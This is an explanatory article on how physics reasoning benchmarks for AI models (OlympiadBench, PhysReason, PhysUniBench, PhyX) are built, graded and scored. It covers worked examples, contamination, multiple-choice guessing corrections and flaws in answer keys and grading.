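# PhysReason, OlympiadBench and PhysUniBench: how physics reasoning benchmarks work and what they measure

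## How a physics problem benchmark works

A physics problem benchmark is a fixed set of physics questions with known answers, used to measure how well an AI model solves physics problems. Researchers give the model every question, compare its answers with the correct ones, and publish the percentage it got right. Most of the models tested are large language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to produce text. Some are multimodal models, which also take images as input and so can use diagrams.

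The questions usually come from material written for students. *OlympiadBench* (He, Luo and colleagues, 2024) takes them from physics olympiads and practice papers for the Chinese college entrance exam. *PhysReason* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) also uses entrance exams and olympiads, but chooses problems with longer solutions and marks the solutions step by step. *PhysUniBench* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2026) uses undergraduate physics questions, each with a diagram. The three benchmarks differ in many details, but they all get from a question to a percentage score in much the same way, so a single problem is enough to show the process.

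### One item and its solution

A benchmark is made up of items. Each item is one question with its diagram, its correct answer and any derivation that comes with it. Zhang and colleagues give the following item as an example of their "easy" level, which covers problems whose solutions have at most five steps and take a student about five minutes.

A small ball A of mass m hangs from a point O on a light string of length L that does not stretch. An identical ball B rests on a smooth table, a distance L directly below O. Someone pulls A up to a height H above the table and lets go. A swings down, hits B head-on at horizontal speed v, and sticks to it. The item has three sub-questions, one for each unknown: the height H, the tension F in the string just before the collision, and the mechanical energy ΔE lost in the collision. The solution takes four steps and uses g for the acceleration due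 to gravity.

1. On the way down the string pulls at right angles to the motion and does no work, so A's potential energy turns entirely into kinetic energy: mgH = ½mv². Hence H = v²/2g.
2. Just before impact A is at the bottom of a circle of radius L, so it accelerates upwards, towards O, at v²/L. The tension acts upwards and the weight downwards, and Newton's second law gives F − mg = mv²/L. Hence F = mg + mv²/L.
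3. The collision conserves momentum. One ball moving at v becomes two balls moving together at v′, so mv = 2mv′ and v′ = v/2.
4. The energy lost is the kinetic energy before minus the kinetic energy after: ΔE = ½mv² − ½(2m)(v/2)² = ¼mv².

The first two sub-questions take one step each and the third takes two, which matters for the scoring. The physics is elementary, but a solver can go wrong by assuming that mechanical energy is conserved throughout. It is conserved during the swing but not during the collision. The diagram adds little here because the text alone specifies every quantity, though this is not true of all items.

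The expressions for H, F and ΔE are the reference answers, also known as the key. The four steps are the worked solution, which is called the gold solution when a grader uses it as the standard for marking. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), an expert audit of six physics benchmarks, distinguishes the answers from the solution because a response need not follow the supplied derivation if its final answer is correct. The key and the worked solution can also be inconsistent. In the printed solution to the two-ball item, the second step repeats the equation F − mg = mv²/L instead of solving it for F, although the answer line gives F correctly.

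### From a response to a percentage

A researcher who runs a benchmark first assembles a prompt, the input the model receives. It contains the question, the diagram if the model can read one, and instructions on the form of the reply. Wang and colleagues require the final answer inside a box, written as a command in LaTeX, a typesetting language for formulas, so that software can find it among the working. Zhang and colleagues ask for numbered steps with one formula in each. In all three benchmarks, the standard prompt contains no solved examples.

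The two-ball item is open-ended, so the model has to produce H, F and ΔE itself rather than pick from listed options, as it would in a multiple-choice question. A multiple-choice version of the third sub-question might list the correct answer, ¼mv², alongside zero, ½mv² and ⅜mv². A model that forgot the mass had doubled would get ⅜mv². Such wrong options are called distractors. With four options, blind guessing scores 25% on average, whereas blindly guessing an open-ended formula scores almost nothing.

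The grader then decides whether the response is correct. It may be a program with fixed rules, a person, or a second language model (an LLM judge). For multiple-choice questions, the grader only has to compare letters. Open-ended answers are harder to check because a correct one can take many forms. For example, a model might correctly write the tension as m(g + v²/L) or describe the energy loss as half of A's kinetic energy at impact. Correct answers can also use different units. *Scaling Physical Reasoning with the PHYSICS Dataset* (Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an answer key that reads 0.6 × 10⁻⁶ m and a model that answers 600 nm.

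The scoring rule determines how the grader's verdicts are converted into a score. An answer-level score gives credit only for final answers. Suppose a model finds H, F and v′ = v/2 correctly but makes a subtraction error and reports the wrong energy loss. If the whole item counts as a single unit, the response scores zero. If the three sub-questions count equally, it scores 67%. Zhang and colleagues instead weight each sub-question by the number of steps in its worked solution. The two correct answers account for two of the four steps, so the response scores 50%.

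A step-level score gives credit for each correct step of a solution. The same response has three correct steps out of four, so it scores 75% if the grader gives no credit for the last one. This is closer to how a teacher marks an exam, and it shows where a solution went wrong. But it also ties the score more closely to one particular derivation. A physicist could get the energy loss in one line from ½μv², where μ is the reduced mass, m/2 for two identical balls. This gives the correct answer, ¼mv², but the response contains no v′ for the grader to match with step 3.

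The benchmark's main score is an average over its questions, usually with each question weighted equally, so it depends on the mix of questions as well as on the model. A model scores higher on a set with a larger share of easy questions, even if its accuracy at each difficulty level is the same in both sets.

### Several attempts at the same question

Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same model can solve the two-ball problem on Monday and miss it on Tuesday. For this reason researchers often run each question several times. Each independent attempt is a roll-out, and there are two common ways to sum up four of them. As Ansari and colleagues define the terms, mean@4 is the average accuracy over the four attempts, and pass@4 is the share of questions that the model solves in at least one of the four. If cᵢ is the number of correct roll-outs on question i, then

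mean@4 = average of cᵢ/4 over all questions

pass@4 = share of questions with cᵢ ≥ 1

If a benchmark has two questions and a model solves the first in all four roll-outs but the second in only one, its mean@4 is (100% + 25%)/2 = 62.5%. Its pass@4 is 100%, because it solved each question at least once. Pass@4 can never be lower than mean@4, and a wide gap between them suggests that the model can reach the answer but does not do so reliably. Mean@4 is the relevant number for someone who asks a question once and can't check the reply. Pass@4 needs particular care on multiple-choice questions, because random guessing among four options hits the right one at least once in four tries about 68% of the time.

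### Contamination

All of this assumes that the test questions are new to the model. Contamination is the presence of test questions or their solutions in a model's training data. A model that has memorized the solution to the two-ball problem can write down F = mg + mv²/L without working anything out, and a grader that looks only at the response can't detect this. Ansari and colleagues point out that benchmarks built from publicly available exercises and exams are open to contamination. Olympiad papers and entrance exams are among the most public sources of physics problems.

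Outsiders can rarely inspect a model's training data, so they test for contamination indirectly. Zheng and colleagues cut a question off at a random point and let the model continue. If its next five tokens (words or pieces of words) match the original exactly, they count the question as contaminated. For the models they checked, the method flagged at most 0.5% of their own test questions. This is good evidence that the models had not memorised the questions word for word, but weaker evidence that they had not learned them in some other form. A model trained on a problem from a Chinese exam paper would probably fail to complete the English translation word for word, but could still reproduce the answer. A more direct remedy is to write new problems, as in *PHYBench* (2025), a set of 500 original questions, though these can also enter training data once someone posts them online.

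### Earlier question sets and the three benchmarks

Before 2024, most physics questions for language models were part of broader tests, and the well-known tests all had limitations. MMLU, a general test of academic knowledge, has only multiple-choice physics questions, without images. ScienceQA has images, but its questions are multiple-choice and at school level. GPQA has graduate-level questions, but they are also multiple-choice and have no diagrams. JEEBench, drawn from the entrance exam for India's engineering colleges, requires multi-step work but has only 123 physics questions, all text-only. SciBench is the closest to a modern benchmark, with open-ended college problems and some diagrams, but its problems are short. Zhang and colleagues counted an average of 2.4 steps per worked solution in ScienceQA, 2.8 in SciBench and 3.6 in GPQA, so the four-step two-ball problem would be longer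 than average in any of them. The strongest models were also scoring increasingly well on the older tests, and He and colleagues wanted questions hard enough to tell those models apart.

OlympiadBench addressed the complaint about difficulty and format, and PhysReason addressed the one about length. PhysReason's solutions average 8.1 steps, and 15.6 in the hardest quarter, against 3.7 for OlympiadBench by the same count. These comparisons are rough because whoever writes a solution decides where each step ends. PhysUniBench was meant to fill a different gap: Wang and colleagues found no large undergraduate set in which every problem has a diagram, although there were plenty of school and olympiad problems and a large undergraduate set without pictures. The table compares the three benchmarks. SymPy, in the last row, is a software library for algebra that can check whether two formulas are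 equal.

| | OlympiadBench | PhysReason | PhysUniBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors | He and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
| Date | February 2024 | February 2025 | June 2025, revised February 2026 |
| Level | Olympiads and Chinese college entrance exam | College entrance exams and olympiads | Undergraduate |
| Physics items | 2,334 | 1,200 | 3,304 |
| Share with diagrams | 84% | 81% | 100% |
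| Question types | Open-ended (2,290) and proofs (44) | Open-ended, split into sub-questions | Open-ended (2,057) and multiple-choice (1,247) |
| Languages | English and Chinese | English | English and Chinese |
| Grader | Fixed rules and SymPy; no automatic grader for proofs | LLM judge, for answers and for steps | Exact match for multiple-choice; SymPy and an LLM judge (GPT-4o) for open-ended |

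Nearly three quarters of OlympiadBench's 8,476 problems are mathematics, so an "OlympiadBench score" with no further label may have little to do with physics. EvalScope, a software package that runs benchmarks, lists the size of every subset on its *OlympiadBench* documentation page. Of the 2,290 physics questions that a program can grade, 1,598 are Chinese entrance-exam questions and 692 are competition problems in English. A model's average over the whole physics part therefore mostly reflects its performance on exam questions.

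Researchers also use subsets of the benchmarks. Because a full run of PhysReason is expensive, Zhang and colleagues made PhysReason-mini, which has 200 problems, 50 from each of four difficulty levels. Later papers give three sizes for OlympiadBench's physics section. Zhang and colleagues give 2,334 problems, the full set, while Wang and colleagues give 1,958, the number with images. Zheng and colleagues, whose own dataset excludes problems that need a picture, give 376, which matches the number of text-only physics problems in EvalScope's list. Two papers can therefore both report OlympiadBench physics results with no questions in common.

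## Where the problems come from

Reusing problems written for students takes much less work than writing thousands of new ones, and existing problems usually come with solutions. The three teams prepared their problems in roughly the same way. They collected documents, converted them to text, removed duplicates, translated where necessary, screened out unsuitable problems and labelled the rest.

### OlympiadBench

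Despite the name, most of the physics in OlympiadBench does not come from olympiads. He and colleagues took their competition problems from six contests:

| Competition | Years | Problems |
|---|---|---|
| International Physics Olympiad (IPhO) | 17 contests from 1984 to 2021 | 381 |
| Asian Physics Olympiad | 2013–2015 | 200 |
| Online Physics Olympiad | 2020–2023 | 132 |
| USA Physics Olympiad | 2017–2021 | 113 |
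| Princeton University Physics Competition | 2020–2022 | 65 |
| European Physics Olympiad | 2019–2022 | 17 |

These add up to 908, but the files that He and colleagues released contain only 736, including the 44 proofs. The removal of duplicates may explain part of the gap, as may the revisions they made to the dataset in March and July 2024.

The other 1,598 physics items come from the Chinese college entrance exam (the gaokao) and its practice papers. OlympiadBench includes them so that it can also measure smaller models, for which olympiad problems are usually too hard. Competition problems make up the remaining 32% of the physics items. The three international olympiads supplied 598 of the 908 problems in the table, so they account for about a fifth of the physics items if the missing problems are spread evenly over the contests.

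OlympiadBench keeps its problems in their original languages, English for the competitions and Chinese for the exams. If a model does better on the English physics problems than on the Chinese ones, the reason could be the language or the type of problem, and the scores alone don't show which.

To convert the PDFs, the team used Mathpix, a program that recognises text and formulas in page images. Team members then compared the output with the original pages and corrected it, since a lost minus sign or exponent can change the answer. To find duplicates, they had a small language model turn each problem into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its content. They compared two vectors a and b by the cosine of the angle between them:

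cos θ = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

A value near 1 means the two problems are very similar. Comparing problems this way catches reworded copies that a word-for-word comparison would miss, but it can also flag two different problems about the same apparatus.

Finally, the team labelled each item's topic by hand. Mechanics has 1,010 items, electromagnetism 714, thermodynamics 248, modern physics 209 and optics 153. Nearly three quarters of the items are in mechanics or electromagnetism.

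### Progressive problems

An olympiad paper has a few long problems, each with many lettered parts. OlympiadBench treats the parts as separate items, which is why 17 IPhO contests yield 381 of them, about 22 per contest. Later parts often build on earlier ones, and He and colleagues call such series progressive problems. Their example comes from the 2021 IPhO. It concerns a thin ring of radius R and charge q that focuses a beam of electrons, much as a glass lens focuses light. Three of its parts show how the answers depend on each other:

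- **B.1** asks for the constant β in Φ(r) ≈ q(α + βr²), the electric potential in the plane of the ring at a small distance r from its centre. The answer is β = 1/(16πε₀R³), where ε₀ is the electric constant.
- **C.1** asks for the focal length f. The ring is charged only while the electrons cross a thin region of thickness d. An electron with mass m, charge −e and speed v therefore feels an inward force of 2e|q|βr for a time d/v. This gives it an inward speed of 2e|q|βrd/(mv), so it reaches the axis after a distance f = mv²/(2e|q|βd).
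- **C.2** places the electron source at a distance b from the ring and asks for the distance c at which the electrons meet again. The usual lens formula, 1/b + 1/c = 1/f, gives c = bf/(b − f).

A model that saw only C.2 would not know what β stands for, so OlympiadBench gives each question like this a "context" field containing the shared description, the linked questions and their answers. A contestant who gets the focal length f wrong in C.1 carries the mistake into C.2, but a model given this field already has the correct f and only needs the lens formula.

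A score on progressive problems therefore measures how often a model can take the next step from a correct starting point, not how often it could solve the whole problem. Suppose a problem has five parts, each depending on the one before, and a model solves each part 80% of the time when the earlier answers are right. Its benchmark score would be 80%, but if its errors are independent, it would solve all five parts unaided only about 33% of the time (0.8⁵).

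Splitting the problems also discards the olympiad's marking scheme. In the ring problem, part A.1 is worth 0.3 points and B.1 is worth 1.5, but each counts as one item in OlympiadBench.

Progressive problems are common in the competition part. OlympiadBench divides 231 of that part's text-only questions into 157 that belong to a linked series and 74 that stand alone. GPT-4V, OpenAI's multimodal model of the time, solved 18.5% of the linked questions but only 1.4% (one question) of the others. The text-only GPT-4 scored 14.9% and 4.1%. The answers supplied in the context field may well have helped, but the comparison can't show how much, because the two groups contain different problems and a linked series often opens with an easy part.

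In PhysReason, Zhang and colleagues instead keep all the linked sub-questions of a problem in one item and ask the model to answer them in a single response. The model has to work from its own earlier results, as a student would.

### PhysReason

Zhang and colleagues selected 1,200 problems from more than 20,000 different ones, which they had collected from 1,254 PDFs totalling 27,874 pages. The main sources are IPhO papers from 2008 to 2021, the gaokao and India's JEE Advanced engineering entrance exam from 2010 to 2024, and Chinese provincial and city practice exams from 2015 to 2024. They also took some problems from datasets on Hugging Face, a website where researchers share models and data. One of these datasets was a Russian collection of problems on motion, electricity and heat.

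The team used MinerU to extract the text from the PDFs, then removed duplicates and checked that each problem was complete and unambiguous, with correct expressions and units. Some problems were already in English, and translators translated the rest from Chinese, Hindi and Russian. Engineering PhD candidates with a background in physics checked the translations for accurate technical terms, formulas and meaning.

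The team then excluded any problem whose answer or solution they could find with five minutes of Google searching. They took the idea from GPQA, whose creators call it "Google-proof". But experts wrote the GPQA questions specially for that benchmark, whereas the PhysReason problems come from public exam papers.

Zhang and colleagues then sorted the problems into four classes of 300, according to the theorems involved and the time a student typically needs. "Knowledge" problems apply a particular theorem directly. The other three classes require the solver to combine several theorems, and differ in length:

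| Class | Limit on steps | Student's solving time | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | None stated | None stated | 3.3 |
| Easy | At most 5 | Up to 5 minutes | 5.0 |
| Medium | At most 10 | 5–15 minutes | 8.4 |
| Hard | More than 10 | More than 15 minutes | 15.6 |

The two-ball problem has only four steps, but it counts as "easy" rather than "knowledge" because it combines energy conservation, Newton's second law and momentum conservation.

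The limits seem to be loose in practice. Easy problems average 5.0 steps, and the two-ball problem has fewer than five, so some others probably exceed the five-step limit. The solving times also appear to be estimates, since Zhang and colleagues don't describe timing any students.

The four classes are the same size by design and may not match the mix of difficulty in the original exams, so the score for each class is more informative than the average.

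The problems cover 147 theorems from mechanics, fluids, thermodynamics, electromagnetism, optics, relativity and quantum mechanics. Zhang and colleagues labelled every solution step with the theorem used and the quantity found, so each step can be marked separately.

### PhysUniBench

Wang and colleagues collected undergraduate problems from textbooks, exams, exercises and competitions, but they do not name the books or exams. This makes it harder for outsiders to judge whether a model has already seen the problems. They looked for problems that need several steps of reasoning and avoided those that only require recalling a fact or putting numbers into a formula.

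Like the PhysReason team, Wang and colleagues used MinerU to extract the text from PDFs, but they edited it more heavily than the other teams. They rephrased every problem as an explicit question, added context where a problem could not stand alone, and deleted leftovers such as figure numbers and cross-references. They translated problems in other languages into English or Chinese and checked the translations by hand. They also removed questions that an AI model solved in all 16 attempts, and based the difficulty levels on that model's results instead of students' solving times.

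The benchmark covers eight subfields: classical mechanics, electromagnetism, optics, thermodynamics, quantum mechanics, relativity, solid state physics, and molecular, atomic and subatomic physics. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it omits some topics, such as acoustics.

The subfields vary widely in size, with mechanics and electromagnetism making up 67% of the multiple-choice questions. The published accuracies are precise enough to calculate how many of these questions each subfield has. The relativity scores, for example, go up in steps of 1/33, so there must be 33 relativity questions. The same method gives 455 questions in mechanics, 384 in electromagnetism, 133 in optics, 74 in molecular, atomic and subatomic physics, 64 in thermodynamics, 53 in quantum mechanics and 51 in solid state physics. These counts add up to 1,247, which matches the number of multiple-choice questions in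 the benchmark.

The imbalance is greater in English. By the same method, 350 of the 393 English multiple-choice questions are in mechanics or electromagnetism, two are in relativity and none are in quantum mechanics. Wang and colleagues report a score of 0% for every model in English quantum mechanics, and take the low scores there and in relativity as a sign that these subjects demand more reasoning. The quantum mechanics scores are almost certainly zero because there were no questions to answer, and two relativity questions are too few to support any conclusion.

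### Precautions against leakage

The OlympiadBench team took olympiad problems from PDFs on official websites and converted the files themselves to reduce the risk of contamination, which they call data leakage. They reasoned that models were less likely to have trained on text in this form. This was plausible when developers trained mainly on ordinary web pages, because formulas in a PDF are hard to extract without special software.

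Developers now take training text from PDFs on a large scale. Hugging Face's *FinePDFs* (2025) describes extracting about 3 trillion tokens from the PDFs in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. The team had already nearly exhausted the archive's web pages. For *Olmo 3* (2025), a family of open language models, the Allen Institute for AI assembled a dataset of 160 million PDFs. Its filters kept mainly English documents, so Chinese exam papers are unlikely to be in it. Neither example proves that a model has trained on the olympiad papers, but the PDF format no longer keeps them out of training data.

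Official papers are also easy to find. According to ComPADRE, an online library of physics teaching materials, the IPhO website links to the problems and solutions of every contest since 1967. *Benchmarking Foundation Models with Retrieval-Augmented Generation in Olympic-Level Physics Problem Solving* (2025) introduces a dataset with IPhO problems from 1967 to 2023. He and colleagues' argument about official PDFs applies only to the olympiad problems. They obtained the exam questions, which make up more than two thirds of the physics problems, from Wisdom Way AI Lab, where three of them work.

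PhysReason's search test removes problems whose solutions appear on pages that Google ranks highly. These well-known problems are probably also the ones that appear most often in training data, so removing them should reduce contamination. But a manual search doesn't check the training data itself, which can include pages that Google ranks too low for anyone to find in five minutes, as well as pages that have since disappeared from the web.

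Zhang and colleagues searched for solutions after translating the problems. If they used the English wording, they could easily have missed a Chinese page with the full solution, which a model trained on Chinese text could have learned from. It is also unclear how strictly they applied the rule. The official IPhO solutions are online and sorted by year, so a five-minute search should rule out nearly every IPhO problem, yet they still name the IPhO as a source. They do not report how many problems the search removed.

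Wang and colleagues checked whether PhysUniBench's questions already appeared in other benchmarks. They used a method similar to the duplicate search in OlympiadBench, with a similarity threshold of 0.9 and software that can compare texts across languages. They found 4 similar entries among PhysReason's 1,200 problems and 3 among the 3,000 in PhyX, another physics benchmark with diagrams, so PhysUniBench is largely new as a benchmark. But the low overlap with PhysReason is unsurprising, because PhysUniBench's problems are for undergraduates and PhysReason's are mostly for school students. UGPhysics, a set of undergraduate problems, would have been a more demanding comparison, but Wang and colleagues left it out because it has no diagrams. The check also can't show whether the original textbook problems are in a model's training data.

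Publishing a benchmark creates the risk that models will be trained on its questions. The OlympiadBench team converted PDFs into clean files that put each question next to its solution and final answer, which is a convenient format for training, and posted them online. *s1* (2025), a paper on training models to reason, describes a pool of 59,029 questions that includes 896 from OlympiadBench's mathematics and physics. The s1 team removed questions from AIME, a mathematics contest, because they were using it to test their own model. They had no such reason to remove the OlympiadBench questions. Anyone who later uses OlympiadBench to test a model trained on that pool would have to check for them.

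One alternative is to publish the questions but withhold the answers. The research group GAIR does this for the test portion of OlympicArena, a benchmark with olympiad-level questions in seven subjects. Researchers submit their models' answers for marking, so models can't be trained on the official ones. Developers can still train a model on the questions, using solutions written by another model. The s1 pool contains 4,250 questions from OlympicArena.

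## Multiple-choice and open-ended questions

Of the three benchmarks, only PhysUniBench has both multiple-choice and open-ended questions, and some models score very differently on the two formats. Wang and colleagues conclude that the multiple-choice format is easier for models and may reward superficial cues. Their scores can't establish this, because the multiple-choice and open-ended sets contain different questions. Other researchers have tested the effect of format more directly by asking models the same questions with and without options.

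### What the options give away

A multiple-choice question contains its own correct answer, and a solver can sometimes find it without deriving it. Take the string tension in the two-ball problem, where a ball of mass m on a string of length L reaches the lowest point at speed v. Suppose the options are:

- A: mv²/L
- B: mg − mv²/L
- C: mg + mv²/L
- D: mg + mv²L

Option D can't be right because it adds two quantities with different units. Option A gives zero tension when the ball hangs still and v is zero, but the string still has to carry the ball's weight. Option B makes the string go slack as the ball swings faster, but the tension should increase. The solver can therefore choose C by elimination, without writing down Newton's second law.

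Solvers can also take a shortcut by working backwards from the options. For example, a problem might involve finding when a ball lands if someone throws it upwards at 20 m/s from the top of a 25 m cliff (taking g as 10 m/s²). In an open-ended version, the solver has to solve 25 + 20t − 5t² = 0. If the options are 3, 4, 5 and 6 seconds, the solver can just substitute each one into the equation and find that 5 works.

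Physicists routinely use checks like these, so multiple-choice questions test a real skill, though a different one from producing a solution.

Some of PhysUniBench's published examples contain clues of this kind. In a question about the magnetic field between two colliding particle beams, three options are in tesla and the fourth is in GeV/cm, which is not a unit of magnetic field. Someone who can't solve the problem can rule out the fourth option and improve the odds of guessing correctly from one in four to one in three. A question about light passing through a prism includes both y√3 and y × tan 60° as options, which are the same length. Only one option can be correct, so both must be wrong, which leaves two options.

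Answer options can also resolve ambiguity in a question. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), a study of physics questions from the expert-level test Humanity's Last Exam, describes an open-ended question about metal fatigue that requires assuming a maximum number of load cycles. The answer key uses 10⁷, but 10⁶ is equally standard, and a model that uses it is marked wrong. A list of options could have shown which value was intended. The study nevertheless excluded multiple-choice questions to reduce lucky guesses.

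### How PhysUniBench sorts its questions

PhysUniBench's questions did not start out in two separate groups. Wang and colleagues gave every question to Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a multimodal model, and let it try 16 times. GPT-4o compared each attempt with the reference answer, and the number of successes decided what happened to the question:

| Correct attempts out of 16 | What happened to the question |
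|---|---|
| 16 | Dropped as too easy |
| 1 to 15 | Kept as an open-ended question |
| 0 | Turned into a multiple-choice question |

For each question that Qwen never solved, the team made a four-option version from the reference answer and three of Qwen's wrong answers, picked at random. Qwen then tried this version another 16 times.

Wang and colleagues also used Qwen's success rate to sort the questions into five difficulty levels, from 1 (easiest) to 5. They chose the boundaries to make the levels about equal in size, and each has between 659 and 663 questions. Level 5 therefore contains roughly the fifth of the questions that Qwen answered correctly least often, which a physicist would not necessarily find hard.

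The same level also means different things in the two formats. A Level 1 multiple-choice question is one that Qwen failed 16 times in a row without options but often got right with them, while a Level 1 open-ended question is one that it usually solved without options.

Qwen can fail all 16 attempts at a question it sometimes solves. If it solves a question 10% of the time, the probability of 16 failures is 0.9¹⁶, or about 19%. So chance partly determines each question's format.

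Some questions may also have become multiple-choice for reasons unrelated to difficulty. One example asks which photon energy will not excite or ionise a hydrogen atom in its ground state. The answer key gives 12.29 eV, and the printed solution calls it "option (b)", so the question was probably multiple-choice in its original source. Without the options, it has infinitely many correct answers, such as 5 eV or 11 eV. If Qwen saw the question without them, it could have given a correct answer in all 16 attempts and been marked wrong each time.

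### A test built from one model's mistakes

Question writers often have to invent distractors, and a solver can quickly dismiss an implausible one. Qwen produced its wrong answers while trying to solve the problem, so they are likely to be more plausible as distractors.

The drawback is that the test is hardest for Qwen and for models that make similar mistakes. An earlier version of the paper lists Qwen's multiple-choice accuracy from Level 1 to Level 5 as 60.5%, 45.1%, 31.6%, 16.8% and 12.3%. On Levels 4 and 5, it scores below the 25% expected from random guessing because the options include errors it tends to make. OpenAI's o4-mini scores 37.5% on Level 5. Qwen's low scores on Levels 4 and 5 result from how the team built the test, so they are a poor basis for comparing it with other models.

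Wang and colleagues take the fall in accuracy from Level 1 to Level 5 as evidence that the levels reflect difficulty. For Qwen this is circular, since its own results defined the levels. The other models' results are better evidence. On the multiple-choice questions, for example, GPT-4o's accuracy falls from 54.7% at Level 1 to 27.1% at Level 5, so questions that are hard for Qwen are often hard for GPT-4o too.

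Grading errors can also turn correct answers into distractors, because a correct answer from Qwen counts as wrong if GPT-4o fails to recognise it. This may have happened in a question about two heated metal bars, where options A and C are identical but only C is scored as correct. A model that arrives at this answer has to guess which letter to give.

The answer also appears to be wrong. The bars are 5 m of zinc and 12 m of iron, joined at one end, and the question asks for the point on the zinc bar that stays at a constant distance from the free end of the iron bar. Heating by 100 K moves the iron's free end 12 mm away from the joint, and moves a point on the zinc 3 mm for every metre between it and the joint. Both move 12 mm if the point is 4 m from the joint, which is 8 m from the iron's free end. The key gives 11 m, and 8 m is not among the options. A model that solves such a problem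 correctly will be marked wrong on every attempt, so selecting the questions that a model never gets right also selects questions with wrong keys.

### The scores and the correction for guessing

These are the scores of three models in the revised version of PhysUniBench, with the multiple-choice scores also corrected for guessing:

| Model | Open-ended | Multiple-choice | Multiple-choice, corrected |
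|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 51.6% | 63.6% | 51.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59.7% | 55.5% | 40.7% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 42.7% | 26.9% | 2.5% |

The correction assumes that a model either knows the answer or guesses blindly among the four options. If it knows a share k of the answers, its score s in per cent is

s = 100k + 25(1 − k)

and solving for k gives

k = (s − 25)/75

For GPT-5 this is (63.6 − 25)/75, or 51.5%. Its 12-point advantage on the multiple-choice questions disappears entirely.

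An earlier version of the PhysUniBench paper reported results for six older models, all of which scored higher on the multiple-choice questions than on the open-ended ones. GPT-4o scored 33.7% and 20.9% respectively. After the correction for guessing, its multiple-choice score falls to 11.6%, and the other five models' multiple-choice scores also fall below their open-ended scores. The overall multiple-choice scores in that version seem too low for some models, since GPT-4o's scores on the five levels average 38.1%. But using the level averages instead changes the result only for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Guessing alone could therefore account for most of the apparent advantage of multiple choice in PhysUniBench.

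The correction is only an approximation. A model that can rule out one or two options guesses better than one in four, so the formula overstates how many answers it knows. Attractive distractors have the opposite effect. Qwen's 12.3% on Level 5 becomes −17%, which is impossible for a share of known answers. *Translating the Force Concept Inventory in the age of AI* (2025), a study that gave a model a standard test of basic mechanics in many languages, also found that wrong answers clustered on particular distractors on questions that were difficult for the model.

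GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 also swap places, with GPT-5 leading by 8.1 points on the multiple-choice questions and trailing by 8.1 on the open-ended ones. The standard error of each score is between 1 and 1.5 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. However, each question appears in only one format, so the models may differ in which questions they can solve rather than in how well they choose or produce answers.

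The multiple-choice set also contains only questions that Qwen could not solve, and it probably has more wrong answer keys. Models are told to solve the open-ended problems step by step, but to answer the multiple-choice questions with only a letter. A reasoning model such as GPT-5 works through the problem before it replies, but GPT-4o may have to choose without any working. GPT-5's nearly equal scores of 51.5% and 51.6% could mean that options don't help it, or equally that they help it a lot and make up for harder questions.

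### Two results that need another explanation

Gemini-2.5-Pro's 26.9% on the multiple-choice questions is what blind guessing would produce. With 1,247 questions, the standard error of a guesser's score is

√(0.25 × 0.75/1247) ≈ 1.2 percentage points

so 26.9% is only about one and a half standard errors above 25%. Yet the same model solves 42.7% of the open-ended questions.

Unlike the other models, it also doesn't become less accurate on the harder levels. Even a model that was bad at these questions should do better on the easy ones. In the earlier version of the results, where it scored 26.5% overall, it got 23.2% on Level 1, 34.3% on Level 5, and between 24% and 30% in seven of the eight subfields.

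A more likely explanation is a technical fault, such as a failure to extract the answer. A grading program has to find the chosen letter in the model's reply, which may be "D", "(D)" or a sentence that mentions several options. EvalScope's *phyx_mc* page, on the multiple-choice version of the physics benchmark PhyX, describes an optional mode that sends a reply to an LLM judge if the program can't find a letter. Wang and colleagues describe a similar fallback, but their instructions are inconsistent, because the evaluation protocol expects the answer in a box while the multiple-choice prompt asks only for a letter.

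If the program had marked unreadable replies as wrong, the score would have moved towards zero, and ending up so close to 25% would be a coincidence. The score would be about 25% on every level if the program regularly picked up the wrong letter, or if the options were in a different order in the prompt and the key. Only the model's raw replies could show which of these happened, if any. Until someone checks them, the 26.9% is not good evidence of how well Gemini does physics.

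GPT-5's results by language are also odd. It gets 72.6% of the Chinese multiple-choice questions right but only 44.0% of the English ones. The mix of subjects doesn't explain this, because the gap is just as wide within mechanics (74.6% and 42.9%) and electromagnetism (74.8% and 43.4%). It is also much wider than for older models:

| Model | Chinese | English | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 40.5% | 32.6% | 7.9 |
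| o3 | 47.2% | 35.9% | 11.3 |
| GPT-5 | 72.6% | 44.0% | 28.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.3% | 34.1% | 31.2 |

GPT-5 is unlikely to be that much worse at physics in English. The Chinese and English questions are not translations of each other, so the difference may come from the questions. More of the English questions may have wrong answer keys. A wrong key lowers the score of a strong model that answers correctly, but makes little difference to a model that is mostly guessing, so the gap would widen as models improve. Or the newer models may have seen more of the Chinese questions in training. The scores are consistent with both explanations.

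### The same questions in both formats

To measure the effect of the format, researchers have to ask the same question twice, once with options and once without. PhyX makes this possible for physics. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *PHYX*, had annotators prepare every question in both formats. They then tested models on a sample of 1,000 questions. These are some of the results for the version in which the text doesn't repeat what the image shows, with the guessing correction added:

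| Model | Open-ended | Multiple-choice | Multiple-choice, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 51.2% | 62.9% | 50.5% |
| o4-mini | 45.8% | 86.9% | 82.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 42.2% | 64.5% | 52.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 36.3% | 67.5% | 56.7% |
| InternVL3-78B | 33.1% | 46.9% | 29.2% |
| GPT-4o | 32.5% | 57.6% | 43.5% |
| o3-mini | 31.5% | 76.9% | 69.2% |

Guessing explains DeepSeek-R1's gain but not o4-mini's. If o4-mini had solved 45.8% of the questions and guessed the rest, it would have scored about 59%. It scored 86.9%, so guessing leaves about 28 percentage points unexplained. The format also changes the ranking. DeepSeek-R1 ranks first on open-ended questions but sixth on multiple choice.

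Part of the gap may come from the grading. Shen and colleagues had an LLM judge grade each open-ended answer several times and accepted the answer only if the judge approved it every time. Strict judging lowers open-ended scores without affecting most multiple-choice scores.

Shen and colleagues also conclude that multiple choice narrows the gap between strong and weak models, but their figures don't really support this. Scores range more widely on the multiple-choice questions, from 27.8% to 86.9%, than on the open-ended ones, from 3.4% to 51.2%.

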